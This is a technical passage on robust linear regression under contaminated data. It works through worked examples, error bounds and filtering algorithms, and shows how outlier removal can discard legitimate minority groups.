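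The hidden-direction example is their construction with a group of weight 1%. Let a be uniform on [−1, 1] and let the label be y = a. The two inputs are (a, a) for 99% of the population and (10a, a) for the other 1%. The vector (0, 1) predicts every label exactly, but any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit the majority perfectly, so identifying (0, 1) requires data from the rare group.

Suppose the adversary deletes the rare group. Least-squares software that chooses the smallest-norm vector among the perfect fits then returns (½, ½). This vector has zero error on the majority. For a member of the rare group it predicts 5.5a instead of a, so its expected squared error on that group is 4.5²/3 = 6.75. Predicting 0 for everybody would give that group an error of 0.33. The average risk is only 0.0675, because the group has a weight of 1%.

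The adversary can do as much harm with half as many changes by replacing half of the rare examples with mirror images, which have inputs (a, 10a) and label a. Now 0.5% of the data support the vector (0, 1) and another 0.5% support (1, 0). The corresponding attack on a clean population whose rare group has inputs (a, 10a) produces exactly the same data. An estimator must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and a short calculation shows that every vector has an average risk of at least 0.05 in one of them. A Huber adversary, who cannot remove anything, gets the same result by adding mirror images at a contamination rate of 0.99%.

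The factor of 10 in the example is 1/√0.01. For a group of weight p, Klivans and colleagues use the factor 1/√p, so a rarer group has larger inputs and its contribution to the average risk doesn't vanish. As p approaches 0, the unavoidable risk rises to 0.067, a fifth of the risk of predicting 0 for everyone.

In this example, exhaustive search over subsets still finds (0, 1) if the number of points the adversary alters is less than half the size of the rare group. The adversary and the search can each remove fewer than half of the rare examples, so at least one genuine rare example remains. Only (0, 1) fits both that example and the majority. This argument requires exact labels, because with observation noise the few remaining rare examples would determine the vector only roughly.

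Klivans and colleagues also bound the average absolute error, instead of the squared error, without assuming hypercontractivity. This guarantee requires a bounded condition number κ. The bound on the excess error is of order √(κε) times the typical size of the labels and residuals, so it does not vanish even when the labels are exact. In the hidden-direction example, where κ is 9, the guarantee allows an average absolute error of about 0.17 at ε = 0.01 if the unknown constant is set to 1. The vector (½, ½) satisfies this bound with an average absolute error of 0.02, although its average absolute error on the rare group is 2.25.

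### The corruption rate must stay below the weight of the group

The lemma's limit ε < 0.2025/C² excludes such cases through the constant C. The size of the effect follows from a direct calculation, made here from the definition and not taken from any of the papers. Suppose that in some direction z is zero outside a group of weight p, and that m is the average of z² inside the group. Then E[z²] = pm. The average of z⁴ inside the group is at least m², so E[z⁴] is at least pm². Therefore

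C² ≥ E[z⁴]/(E[z²])² ≥ pm²/(pm)² = 1/p.

The lemma's condition then requires

ε < 0.2025p.

If only one group varies in some direction, the corruption rate must be below about a fifth of that group's share of the data. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, the limit is about 0.2%.

In the hidden-direction example, the relevant direction is the difference between the two inputs, which is 0 for the majority and 9a for the rare group. Since a is uniform, the bound is multiplied by a's own ratio of 1.8, so C² = 1.8/0.01 = 180. The lemma then allows at most 0.11% corruption, about one example in 900. Imitation makes every estimator fail at 0.5%, so the lemma's limit is within a factor of five of the true one. The stricter condition for the polynomial-time algorithm, 100C√ε < 0.9, allows fewer than one false example in two million.

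Assuming bounds on higher moments helps only a little. For a general even k, the same calculation gives C ≥ p^(−(1−2/k)), and the lemma's condition becomes ε < 0.45^(k/(k−2)) · p. The factor multiplying p is 0.20 for k = 4 and 0.30 for k = 6, and it approaches 0.45 as k grows. The factor is expected to stay below 0.5, because an adversary who can alter half of the group can hide the direction completely.

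The rest of the population usually also varies in the directions where a rare group varies, though the group may vary more. The next table shows the ratio E[z⁴]/(E[z²])² for a group of weight 1% when z is Gaussian with mean zero both inside and outside the group.

| Standard deviation of z in the group, relative to the rest | C² must be at least | Corruption rate the lemma allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.8% |
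| 3 | 4.6 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 77 | 0.26% |
| 30 | 240 | 0.083% |
| z is zero outside the group | 300 | 0.068% |

A group with three times the usual spread hardly affects the limit, while one with ten times the usual spread reduces it by a factor of 25.

The condition restricts only the inputs. In the opposite-slope example, both groups have the same standard normal input, so C² is 3 regardless of the minority's weight. Bakshi and Prasad's theorem also requires the residuals of the best linear function to be hypercontractive, and the minority affects this second condition. Its residuals are so much larger than the majority's that E[r⁴]/(E[r²])² is 49, compared with 3 for Gaussian noise, which doubles the factor that multiplies √ε · √opt in their bound. A rare group with its own slope therefore weakens the guarantee without violating its assumptions, as long as the constants remain finite.

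### Rare groups with large inputs

A rare group can limit the accuracy of every estimator even when C is small. Klivans and colleagues tried to show this with an example, but C is not small in their example. The second of its two inputs is almost zero outside a rare group, which makes it another hidden direction, with C² of about 1/ε.

Bakshi and Prasad repair the construction by giving the second input ordinary variation in the rest of the population. The second input is uniform on [−1, 1] with probability 1 − ε and equals ±ε^(−1/4) otherwise, so C² stays below 11 as ε falls. In one version of the population, every label equals the second input. The other version differs only in that points with a large second input have the label 0. These points are an ε fraction of the population, so an adversary can make the two versions indistinguishable.

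With ε = 0.01 the rare inputs are ±3.2, about five times the typical size of the others. The best slope for the second input is 1 in the first version and 0.77 in the second. The paper's formula for the second slope omits a factor of 3, which does not change how the result scales with ε. The two lines' predictions typically differ by 0.15, so an estimator that cannot tell the versions apart is off by at least 0.076 in one of them. In general the gap is of order √ε in prediction error, or ε in average risk. Bakshi and Prasad's algorithm achieves this rate when the noise may depend on the inputs.

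Unlike in the hidden-direction example, here we can learn fairly well from the majority how the input affects the label. But we don't know whether the 1% with large inputs follow the majority's rule or a different one. Because their inputs are large, the best line for the whole population differs between the two cases.

Their matching example for independent noise has the same weakness as the one from Klivans and colleagues, since its C² also grows like 1/ε. It shows that an error of order ε^(3/4) is unavoidable if C may grow in this way, but leaves open whether it is unavoidable when C is fixed.

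### Data with many small groups

Klivans and colleagues justify assuming hypercontractivity by pointing out that many distributions satisfy it, including Gaussians, strongly log-concave distributions, the uniform distribution on the corners of a cube and products of bounded distributions. The property is also preserved under linear changes of the inputs, combinations of independent sets of inputs, and mixtures in which no component has too small a weight. Bakshi and Prasad make the same argument. Neither paper tests the condition on a dataset.

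Closure under mixtures matters most for a population made of groups. Suppose each group is hypercontractive with constant C₀ and the smallest has weight p. For any direction, let m be the average of z² in a given group. The population's E[z⁴] is at most C₀² times the weighted average of m², which is at most C₀² times the largest m times the weighted average of m. Since the largest m is at most 1/p times that weighted average, the whole population has

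C² ≤ C₀²/p.

A finite mixture of Gaussian groups is thus always hypercontractive, but the constant may be as large as 3/p. The lower bound shows that the constant must sometimes be at least 1/p.

C can stay small even when there are many small groups. If the groups' averages of z² differ by at most a factor R in every direction, the same argument gives C² ≤ C₀²R, which does not depend on p. For 100 Gaussian groups of 1% each and R = 4, C² is at most 12 and the lemma allows 1.7% corruption. An adversary could then delete an entire group without invalidating the bound on the average risk. The condition seems most reasonable for populations of this kind, which might include patients from many similar hospitals whose measurements vary over much the same range.

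Data with rare categories are a harder case. Analysts often represent a category, such as a rare disease, as an input that is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. If a fraction p of the population belongs to the category, then E[z⁴] = E[z²] = p, and the ratio is 1/p. Subtracting the mean, as Bakshi and Prasad's definition does, barely changes this. For p = 0.01, the ratio falls from 100 to 98. One such column for a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 limits the corruption rate to 0.02%, no matter how small the ratio is for the other inputs. Merging rare categories into one column lowers C, but then the model cannot learn a separate coefficient for each.

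Some algorithms use the condition as a rule for choosing data. Bakshi and Prasad's program accepts only a selection of examples whose inputs are hypercontractive with a constant set in advance. *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) describes regression as a search for a reweighted sample that meets two requirements, one of which is hypercontractivity. If the analyst sets the constant to the Gaussian value and the clean population contains a hidden direction, the clean data themselves fail the requirement, so the search must leave out or replace part of the rare group. A constant of 1/p or more would admit the group, but it would also admit equally extreme false examples, up to the same weight. The definition doesn't determine which constant to use, because the choice depends on whether the extreme examples are genuine.

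## The two noise levels in the bounds

The error bounds also depend on the observation noise σ and the corruption rate ε, and an analyst rarely knows either exactly. The recovery bound σε log(1/ε) is proportional to σ, so halving σ halves the guaranteed error at any corruption rate. This holds only if σ describes the scatter of all the clean data around one line.

### Observation noise and the size of β

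The basic bound of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart has the factor √(σ² + ‖β‖²) where their main bound has σ. The first factor is the standard deviation of the label, because inputs with variance 1 add ‖β‖² to the label's variance.

The ‖β‖ term enters the basic bound through the filter, which checks for extra variance in the products yx. To shift the average of these products by s, an ε share of false points must lie about s/ε from the average, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. The filter stops once the extra variance is below about (σ² + ‖β‖²) ε log²(1/ε), because the variance of clean samples can deviate by that much. It can therefore miss a shift of up to √(σ² + ‖β‖²) · ε log(1/ε).

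Refitting on residuals removes the part of the label's variance that comes from β. After a first estimate β̂, the residuals y − ⟨β̂, x⟩ follow a linear model with the same noise and the much shorter coefficient vector β − β̂. With ‖β‖ = 10, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and the hidden constant set to 1, the first pass leaves an error of 1.5, and the next three reduce it to 0.22, 0.037 and 0.016. Further passes approach the main bound of 0.015.

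The number of passes grows with log ‖β‖, and in the simplest version each pass needs fresh examples. Reusing examples is risky because the current estimate may depend on them. If an estimate points along the inputs of one clean example, that example has a residual of about √d and adds about d²/n to the variance that the filter checks. The filter would then need about d² examples to distinguish this clean example from a false one.

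Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart solve this by setting aside the examples with the largest residuals while they filter the products, then putting them back. They also start from least squares, so they don't need repeated passes. The algorithm does not need σ as an input, because it estimates the typical residual from the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

### Labels without noise

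At σ = 0 the main bound is zero, so the algorithm recovers β exactly even though some of the data are false.

When only the labels can be false, exact recovery is possible even if most of them are. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, study labels of the form

y = ⟨β, x⟩ + z,

where z is exactly zero with probability α and can otherwise have any distribution, provided that it is independent of x. Contamination of this kind is called oblivious. The share α of clean labels can be far below one half.

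A search for a vector that fits more than d examples exactly can recover β. With normally distributed inputs, any vector other than β fits at most d examples exactly, with probability one. Since β fits every clean example, the search succeeds once the data contain more than d of them, which takes about d/α examples in total. But trying all the candidates takes exponential time, and the known efficient algorithms need about d/α² examples. With 100 inputs and 1% clean labels, that is a million examples instead of 10,000.

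Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the factor 1/α². They prove that an efficient statistical-query algorithm must make at least one query that takes about √d/α² examples to simulate, or 100,000 in this case. They conjecture that the true requirement is d/α². The hard case in their proof uses errors z that are whole multiples of a small spacing. Such errors are exactly zero often enough to satisfy the model, but they are hard to distinguish from continuous Gaussian noise using statistical queries. With continuous noise, no method could succeed with so few examples.

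The advantage of exact labels disappears as soon as σ is positive. Every method then needs about d/α² examples, and the error is of order σ√(d/n)/α.

The theory can treat a group as contamination only if z is independent of x. A minority whose labels are all 5 units higher than everybody else's fits the model, with z = 5 for its members, if membership is independent of the inputs. In the opposite-slope example, z = −2x for the minority, which depends on x, so the theorem does not apply. With σ = 0, a search for the line through the most points would still recover the majority's slope of 1 exactly, because 95% of the points lie on that line.

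### Corruption rates at which a bound lapses

As ε grows, a bound weakens, and above some threshold it gives no guarantee. That threshold can be at most 1/2, because an adversary who controls half the data can make that half follow a second line, and it is then impossible to tell from the data which line is the clean one. When both inputs and labels are contaminated, *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* states that a bounded error requires ε < 1/2.

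Most proofs stop working much earlier. Solving the inequality in the residual argument of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart for the error e gives

e ≤ σ · Kε log(1/ε) / √(1 − (Kε log(1/ε))²),

where K is the constant that the O-notation hides, but only if Kε log(1/ε) is less than 1. At ε = 0.05 the bound is 0.15σ for K = 1, 0.50σ for K = 3 and 2.1σ for K = 6. For K above 6.7 the inequality no longer limits e. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart require only a "sufficiently small" ε, so we cannot tell whether 5% is within their range. The threshold in the lemma of Klivans and colleagues is explicit, but it depends on the inputs and falls with the weight of a group that alone varies in some direction.

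For fast algorithms that use about d examples, the threshold also depends on the condition number κ. Rescaling each input separately removes the part of κ that comes from units, but not the part that comes from correlation between inputs. For example, if two instruments measure nearly the same quantity, and their readings each have variance 1 and have correlation 0.99, the variance is 1.99 along their sum and 0.01 along their difference, so κ = 199. An algorithm that needs ε below about 1/κ then tolerates about 0.5% corruption, and one that needs ε below 1/κ² tolerates about one false example in 40,000.

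Adil and colleagues compare this with the related problem of estimating a mean when the covariance is unknown. In both problems, the error of efficient algorithms with about d examples grows like √(κε), but the guarantee for mean estimation still holds when ε is constant and κ is large, while the known guarantees for regression do not.

The alternative is to estimate the covariance first, which now takes fewer examples when the corruption rate is low. Adil and colleagues cite a 2025 algorithm that needs about ε²d² + d examples, up to an arbitrarily small extra power of d. For 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 20,000 examples instead of 100 million.

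### Guessing the corruption rate

Most of these algorithms take ε as an input, and guessing it too low has different consequences from guessing it too high. The algorithm of Klivans and colleagues keeps a 1 − ε share of the examples, so if the guess is too low, some false examples have to stay. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and the labels are exactly y = x, but 3% of the examples are false copies of the point (10, −10). An exhaustive search with ε = 0.03 removes them all and returns a slope of 1. With ε = 0.01 it can remove only a third of them, and the slope is −0.35. An adversary can bring the slope arbitrarily close to −1 by moving the false points further out along the line y = −x.

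If the guess is too high but still below the threshold, the guarantee remains valid, because a sample with 1% false examples also has at most 5% false examples. But the bound is weaker, and the algorithm may leave out valid data. In the opposite-slope example with no corruption, a search that may drop 1% of the examples drops the 20% of the minority with the most extreme inputs, which raises the fitted slope from 0.90 to 0.96.

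*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) studies data in which every point has its own probability of being corrupted. Its guarantees still hold if the assumed rates are too low by at most a constant factor, and it suggests estimating upper limits on the rates from past performance. A hospital that has audited its old records could do this, but the estimates would not cover a new kind of error.

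An estimator can also adapt to an unknown ε. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024), a paper on missing data, uses a method that works in three steps:

1. Choose a grid of guesses, such as 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and compute an estimate for each.
2. Around each estimate, draw a ball whose radius is the error bound for that guess.
3. Return the estimate for the smallest guess whose ball shares a common point with the balls of all larger guesses.

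If the true rate is 3%, the balls for 4%, 8% and 16% all contain the true vector, so they overlap and the method chooses 4% or less. If it chooses a smaller guess, that ball overlaps the 4% ball, and the estimate's distance from the true vector is at most three times the radius of the 4% ball. Not knowing ε therefore increases the error bound by a constant factor and requires a slightly stricter failure probability for each guess.

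### How accurate is the estimate?

The analyst who uses this method has a good estimate but does not know how good, because its error bound still contains the true ε. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, showed how much this costs for the simplest problem, the mean of normally distributed numbers with variance 1. With a known ε, the shortest valid confidence interval has a length of order 1/√n + ε. With an unknown ε, the order is

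1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).

With all constants set to 1, the two formulas give 0.05 and 0.85 for a million numbers and ε = 0.05. Even on clean data, the second gives 0.27 instead of 0.001, and halving the 0.27 would take 10²⁴ numbers. This happens because a clean sample with mean 0 can look the same as a contaminated sample with a different mean. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) describes the same effect for vectors.

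Yes-or-no data are worse still. If half of all recorded answers are "yes" and up to 10% of the records may be false, the true share could be anything from 44.4% to 55.6%, however many records there are. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) gives an example in which the interval must be at least 0.1 long at every sample size.

In regression the answer depends on what the contamination can reach. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, found that not knowing ε costs only a constant factor if the contamination is oblivious. Their interval contains every slope b for which the average of

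tanh(bx − y) · x

is within about 1/√n of zero. At the true slope, bx − y is minus the error in the label. Because that error is independent of x, and x is symmetric around zero, the average has mean zero whatever the false labels are. The function tanh never exceeds 1, so a huge false label counts no more than a moderately large one. The interval length is of order 1/((1 − ε)√n), which is the best possible even with a known ε. In simulations with 20 inputs, the interval contained the true coefficient at least 95% of the time, with up to 80% of the labels contaminated.

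Xie and colleagues also tried the method on a classic dataset of Boston house prices. Of the 11 coefficients they report, eight are significant at the 5% level under least squares and six under the robust method. After they added very large errors to about a tenth of the labels, four remained significant, including those for crime rate and number of rooms.

This success does not extend to strong or Huber contamination. Xie and colleagues show that if false examples may have any inputs and labels, a clean population with slope 0 can be identical to one with slope 0.01 in which a third of the examples are false. If only the labels can be false, but in a way that depends on x, a clean population with slope 0 can be identical to one with slope 0.07 and 40% contamination. An interval that allows for both possibilities has to contain both slopes, so it cannot become narrower than the gap between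 them, however much data there is.

The same holds for the opposite-slope population, which can be read as a clean mixture or as a line of slope 1 with 5% contamination. Both readings describe the same distribution of x and y, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

### Disagreement between groups counts as noise

If the analyst treats both groups as clean, the best-fit bound of Klivans and colleagues applies, and σ does not appear in it. Their bound uses the residual r of the best single line, which contains two things: the observation noise and the distance between that line and the line of the person's own group. For two groups with the same standard normal input, slopes that differ by Δ and a minority of weight p, the lowest possible average risk is

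opt = σ² + p(1 − p)Δ².

In the opposite-slope example, opt is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4 = 0.20, and only a twentieth of that is observation noise. A bound proportional to √opt is therefore as large as it would be if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 0.1.

The minority has a larger effect on the additive term, which is √ε · √E[r⁴] before constants, because fourth powers give more weight to the few people whom the line fits badly. If everyone followed y = x, √E[r⁴] would be 0.017. With the 5% minority it is 1.40, about 80 times as much. At ε = 0.05, this makes the additive term 0.31, more than the best possible risk of 0.20. The next table gives the same quantities for other minority weights, with everything else unchanged.

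| Minority weight | Best possible risk | √E[r⁴] | Additive term at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.22 | 0.049 |
| 1% | 0.050 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 2.01 | 0.45 |

A minority group of 1 in 1,000 people raises the best possible risk by only 40% but makes the additive term almost 13 times as large. When σ is small, √E[r⁴] is close to √(3p) · Δ² for a small group, so it shrinks only with the square root of the group's weight p. An analyst who estimates σ from the middle of the residuals, as a robust method does, would hardly notice such a group and would expect a much smaller error than the theorem guarantees.

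Even if σ were zero, so that every label in both groups was exact, the best possible risk would still be 0.19, and nearly all of the additive term would remain.

An analyst can keep σ = 0.1 by treating the minority as corruption and using the recovery bound for the majority's slope. If another 5% of the data are actually false, ε must be 0.10, and the bound, with its constant set to 1, rises from about 0.015 to 0.023. A bound quoted with a small σ assumes that all the data the analyst calls clean share one slope.

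If the data record group membership, a third option is to add an input that equals x for the minority and 0 for everyone else. The coefficients (1, −2) then fit both groups, and the best possible risk drops to 0.01. But the new input varies only within the minority, so C² rises from 3 to 60, and the lemma of Klivans and colleagues then tolerates 0.34% corruption instead of 6.75%.

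## How outlier removal chooses the points it discards

A filter compares the training data with a description of clean data and discards the examples that account for most of the difference. In robust regression, that description is usually one line plus noise of a fixed size. A group with its own slope does not fit it, so the group's examples can deviate from it as much as corrupted examples do. Proofs about filters bound how many clean examples are discarded, but not how many of those come from the same group.

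### Why a shifted average increases the variance

False examples harm the fit by shifting the average of residual times input. An algorithm cannot measure this shift directly, because it does not know which examples are clean, but it can measure the variance of that product. As calculated earlier, a shift of s adds about s²/ε to the variance, so at ε = 0.05 a shift of 0.1 adds about 0.2.

With many inputs, the filter has to check the variance in the right direction. A point with 500 independent standard normal coordinates typically lies about 22 from the mean. An adversary can place 10% of the data in a tight cluster at that distance, so no single false point looks unusual. But the cluster shifts the mean by about 2.2 and raises the variance in its direction from 1 to about 46. The filter finds this direction by computing the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is the direction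 of largest variance.

Deleting points tends to lower the variance, so it doesn't produce the excess variance that filters use to find outliers. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, removed the most extreme points in one direction from a Gaussian sample and ran ten estimators on the rest. None did better than the plain average. The proofs handle deletion by assuming conditions on the clean data, such as stability. A filter cannot detect that an adversary has deleted an entire group.

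### The filter step by step

The main algorithm of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart repeats one procedure until the data pass three tests. For inputs that are uncorrelated and have variance 1, it works as follows:

1. Fit least squares to the current examples. Call the result β′.
2. Estimate the spread σ′ of the residuals from their interquartile range.
3. Compare the average squared residual with σ′². If it is clearly larger, discard the examples with the most extreme residuals and return to step 1.
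4. Set aside, for this pass only, every example whose residual exceeds 6√ln(1/ε) · σ′. At ε = 0.05 that is 10.4σ′.
5. Average the vectors (y − ⟨β′, x⟩)x over the remaining examples. If the inputs vary too much in the direction of this average, discard the most extreme ones and return to step 1.
6. Compute the covariance of the same vectors and find the direction of largest variance. If that variance is clearly above σ′², discard the examples that lie furthest out in this direction, put the set-aside examples back and return to step 1.
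7. If the data pass all three tests, return β′.

At each discarding step, the algorithm searches for a threshold T beyond which the data contain many more examples than clean data would. In a simpler filter from the same paper, the observed share beyond T must be at least twice the largest share clean data could have there, so more than half of the discarded examples are false. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart prove by contradiction that such a T exists whenever the variance test fails. If the share stayed within the limit at every T, the false examples could not have added enough variance to fail the test.

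Step 4 keeps a few clean examples with large residuals from dominating the covariance. The set-aside examples go back into the data because discarding them all might remove more clean examples than false ones. Ignoring them temporarily is safe because data that pass the tests in steps 3 and 5 have nearly the same average product with and without them.

### One pass on the opposite-slope example

The opposite-slope example has a single input, so the search for a direction drops out and the filter only has to examine the numbers (y − β′x)x. Take β′ = 1, the majority's slope. For the majority, the product is noise times x, with mean zero and variance 0.01. For the minority it is close to −2x², with mean −2. The whole population has mean −0.1 and variance

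0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 12.01 − 0.1² = 0.60,

which is 60 times what the clean model allows. The next table shows what different thresholds on the size of the product would discard.

| Threshold | Minority discarded | Majority discarded | Minority's share of all discarded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 6.2% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 0.6% | 84% |
| 1 | 48% | about 0.001% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 32% | almost none | almost 100% |

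With a threshold of 0.4, clean data would have 0.6% of examples beyond it, while the actual data have 3.9%, about six times as many. At 0.2 the ratio is only 1.6, so a rule that requires a factor of two would reject 0.2 as a threshold.

After a pass at 0.4, least squares gives a slope of 0.998 and the variance of the products is 0.009. The filter stops because this variance is below the expected 0.01. About a third of the minority points remain, but their inputs are all between −0.45 and 0.45, too close to zero to affect the slope much. The expected squared error for the whole minority is 4.0.

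The algorithm would actually start from the least-squares slope of 0.90, where the variance is 0.58. A threshold of 1 then discards 47% of the minority and 0.4% of the majority, and the next fit has a slope of about 0.99. In the full algorithm, the residual test of step 3 would fail first, because at β′ = 1 the average squared residual is 0.21 instead of 0.01. The paper's constants are meant to make the proof work and are far too loose for this example. They would rule out every threshold below 20, and fewer than two in 1,000 of the minority lie beyond that. The filter code that Anderson and Phillips describe for estimating means compares the data with the actual tail of the normal distribution.

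### Filtering on gradients

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea to any model trained by minimizing a loss. Its algorithm trains the model as usual and computes the loss gradient for each example, which shows how that example would change the parameters. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the average gradient in that direction. If the total score is too high, the algorithm draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score, discards the examples that score above it and trains again.

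For squared error, the gradient is the residual times the input, apart from its sign, so Sever scores the same vectors as step 6. It needs only a limit, supplied by the analyst, on how much clean gradients vary in any direction, and does not compare the vectors' tails with a Gaussian. This weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee, with error of order √ε for linear regression with independent noise and bounded fourth moments. The proof requires about d⁵/ε² examples.

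With a random threshold, an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In the opposite-slope example at the least-squares fit, the minority makes up 5% of the data but holds 93% of the total score, so on average 93% of the examples discarded in the first round come from it. Sever discards examples if the analyst bases its limit on the majority's gradients, because the minority exceeds that limit. If the analyst sets the limit above 0.58, Sever discards nothing and the slope stays at 0.90.

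Diakonikolas and Kane compare two ways of removing points at random. A common threshold removes every point that scores above it, while independent removal makes a separate random draw for each point. Both have similar guarantees, but on real data with planted outliers the common threshold usually finishes in a few rounds. It can also remove an entire group in a single round if all the group's members have high scores.

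### Trimming the highest losses

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, fit a model, keep the share α of examples with the lowest loss, refit on those and repeat. Discarded examples can return in a later round if their loss under the new model is low enough.

On the opposite-slope example with α = 0.95, the first round drops 84% of the minority and 0.8% of the majority, which raises the fitted slope from 0.90 to 0.996. The second round drops more of the minority, 89%, because the new line fits it even worse. The method's test ignores the input, so it also drops minority points with inputs near zero, which the product filter keeps.

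Shen and Sanghavi prove a result for this kind of population, a mixture of groups with normally distributed inputs and different regression vectors. If α is smaller than the weight of one group and the starting point is close enough to that group's vector, every round moves the estimate closer to that vector, up to an error that depends on the noise. Here the starting slope of 0.90 is 19 times closer to 1 than to −1. The target group need not be the largest, but a small group requires a closer start and less noise. Shen and Sanghavi present convergence to one group as a success because they count the other groups as bad data.

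A minority larger than the trimming budget also loses influence. If 20% of the population follows y = −x, least squares gives a slope of 0.60. Trimming 5% of the data removes the quarter of the minority with the most extreme inputs and no other points, and the slope settles at 0.87. The minority's risk rises from 2.57 to 3.51, although three quarters of its examples remain in the training data.

The loss test and the gradient test can give different results for the same example. An example whose label is wrong by 1 at x = 0.1 has a large loss but a small gradient, so it barely affects the slope. False examples that have already pulled the line towards themselves have a small loss, so trimming by loss keeps them. Shen and Sanghavi's theorems cover false labels but not false inputs.

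Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, filter on the inputs alone and then fit with the Huber loss, which grows like the square of small residuals but only linearly for large ones. In the opposite-slope example both groups have the same inputs, so the filter cannot distinguish the minority. But the Huber loss limits how far each example can pull the line, and if it becomes linear at a residual of 0.4, the slope is about 0.98. The minority therefore has almost no effect on the fit, even though the method discards almost no one. Pensia and colleagues quote a warning from Huber's textbook that, when a minority component is sizable, the statistician's task is "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them".

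### How many clean examples a filter can lose

The guarantee for the filter of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart rests on a count of the false examples still present plus the clean examples that are missing. The adversary has initially replaced εn of the n examples, so this total starts at no more than 2εn. Each pass removes more false examples than clean ones, so the total falls every time. Since the data started with at most εn false examples, the filter discards fewer than εn clean ones over the whole run.

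Other filters have similar limits:

- For a filter with a suitable threshold, *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) includes a proof that each step removes, on average, at least as many false examples as clean ones.
- *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) gives a version that holds with high probability, with a small allowance for bad luck.
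- The filter in *Robust Regression Revisited* lowers the weight of each example in proportion to its score instead of discarding it. As long as the false examples hold at least half of the total weighted score, the clean examples lose no more weight than the false ones.

All of these limits apply to totals, not to each group separately. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 examples from the opposite-slope population, treats both groups as clean and sets ε = 0.05. The minority has 500 members, and the filter may discard up to 500 clean examples. If it chose them in proportion to group size, about 25 would come from the minority. But it chooses by score, and the minority has 93% of the total clean score. The filter could discard all 500 minority members and stay within the limit. The error bound would still hold, because stability, the condition on the clean points, covers the loss of any ε share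 of them. As calculated earlier, a line that fits only the majority has an average risk of 0.21 instead of 0.20.

A strong adversary doubles the number of clean examples that could be lost, because it can delete εn of them before the filter discards up to εn more. At ε = 0.05, a group that makes up almost 10% of the population could disappear.

The count also depends on which examples the analyst calls clean. If the clean model is the majority's line, the minority's 500 examples count as outliers, and discarding them is what the theorem guarantees. The filter does the same calculations either way, apart from the variance limit the analyst chooses.

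### Experiments with regression and classification

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues tested Sever in 2018 on a drug-discovery dataset of 4,084 compounds with 410 inputs each, using 3,084 of the compounds for training. They added false compounds designed to make ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, return coefficients of zero. When the false compounds equalled 10% of the clean data, the mean squared error on the test set was 1.42 for Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the other defences. Without false compounds, the error was 1.23. The false compounds had ordinary losses and distances from the mean, so filters based on those quantities mostly discarded real compounds, and many did worse than no filter.

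For these experiments, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues replaced the random threshold with a fixed rule that removes the top ε/2 share of scores in each of four rounds. At 10% corruption, about 310 of the roughly 3,400 training examples are false, and the rule removes about 630. Sever would discard at least 320 real compounds, a tenth of the clean data, even if it caught every false example. At low corruption rates, every method had a lower test error than ridge regression on the original data. The researchers attribute this to a few natural outliers in the dataset that the filters removed. They do not report whether these were measurement errors or valid but unusual compounds, and the average test error is not enough to tell.

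The second test of Sever used spam detection on Enron emails. With 1% false examples, Sever's worst error over all attacks was 7.3%, against 13.4% to 20.5% for the other methods and 3% without corruption. With 3% false examples, its worst error was 13.5% after two rounds of filtering and 7.4% after a third. Some false emails had a gradient of zero in the first round because the model classified them correctly, and they could be detected only after others had been removed. In these classification tests, Sever computes scores and removes points separately for each class. It removes a larger share when one class is small, in case all the false examples are in that class. Scoring the classes separately protects a small class from comparison with a large one, but does not protect a group within a class in the same way.

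Shen and Sanghavi applied trimming to image classifiers. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, were systematically wrong, trimming raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. Training on the clean examples alone gave 90%. Trimming too much lowered accuracy. On a small sample of handwritten digits with 10% systematic errors, accuracy was 92.4% without trimming, 92.7% when they trimmed 5 percentage points more than the true share of errors, and 90.6% when they trimmed 15 points more.

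In another test, they trained an image generator on a mix of 80% handwritten digits and 20% pictures of clothing. After five rounds, the method selected only digits. It treated the clothing pictures as bad because they were rarer, although they were valid images from another dataset.

### Newer experiments on estimating a mean

In February 2025 Anderson and Phillips published an extensive comparison of filters for estimating a mean, the core task in both the regression filter and Sever. The next table gives their estimates' average distance from the true mean for Gaussian data with 500 dimensions and 10% false points.

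| Method | 500 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Eigenvalue filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Eigenvalue filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy filter, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy filter, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

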